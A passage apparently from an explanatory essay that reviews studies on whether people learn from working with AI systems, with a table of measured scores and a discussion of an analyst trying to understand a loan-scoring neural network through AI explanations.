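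Cohen and colleagues also calculated how a simple rule would have scored on these puzzles. The rule accepted the AI's answer when the AI gave it a much higher probability than any other option, and otherwise used the person's answer. It would have scored 69.5 per cent, compared with 60.5 per cent for the same people making up their own minds. The calculation used answers they had already collected, so the result may not hold up in a new experiment. Still, a program that combined the two answers would have done better than the pair, without any understanding passing between the person and the AI.

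In another of their experiments, 27 people answered each visual puzzle before seeing the AI's answer, after seeing it, and again after seeing an explanation. Their scores went from 37.0 to 49.8 to 48.8 per cent. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer but rose when they saw the explanation, even though the explanation didn't make them more accurate.

### From subjects to networks

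The table uses the lender's symbols. $H_0$ and $H_1$ are people's unaided scores before and after working with the AI, and $C_1$ is the control group's score. $T$ is the AI's score on its own, and $HT$ is the score of people who can use the AI.

| Study | What people had to understand | Scores measured |
|---|---|---|
| Schut and colleagues | A network's ideas about chess | $H_0$, $H_1$ |
| Ai, Langer and colleagues | How to find faults | $H_1$, $C_1$ |
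| Chen, Tang and colleagues | Calculus | $H_0$, $H_1$, $C_1$ |
| Cohen and colleagues, logic | Arguments | $T$, $HT$ |
| Cohen and colleagues, visual puzzles | Patterns | $H_0$, $T$, $HT$ |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 171 comparisons | Various tasks | $H_0$, $T$, $HT$ |

Only the chess study concerned the contents of a network, and it had no control group. None of the studies measured both $HT$ and $H_1$, so they don't show how much of the benefit people kept. Vaccaro and colleagues say their 2026 results don't establish how working with AI affects learning or skill retention.

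Some experiments on predicting a model's outputs are closer to the analyst's case. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, people worked unaided and did little better than chance. Hong and Roth left GPT-4's explanations on the screen.

It is hard to say whether people would learn more or less about a network than about a subject such as calculus. They might learn more because an analyst new to a loan network has almost everything to learn, whereas the calculus students already scored 75 per cent before they practised, which left little room for improvement. But they might learn less because explanations of a network are much harder to check. People could catch ChatGPT-5's mistakes on the LSAT because they could follow the arguments themselves, but the analyst can't follow the network's calculations.

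She has one advantage over the people in most of the 74 studies that Berger and colleagues examined, because she can test the explainer's predictions on the network itself and get feedback within seconds.
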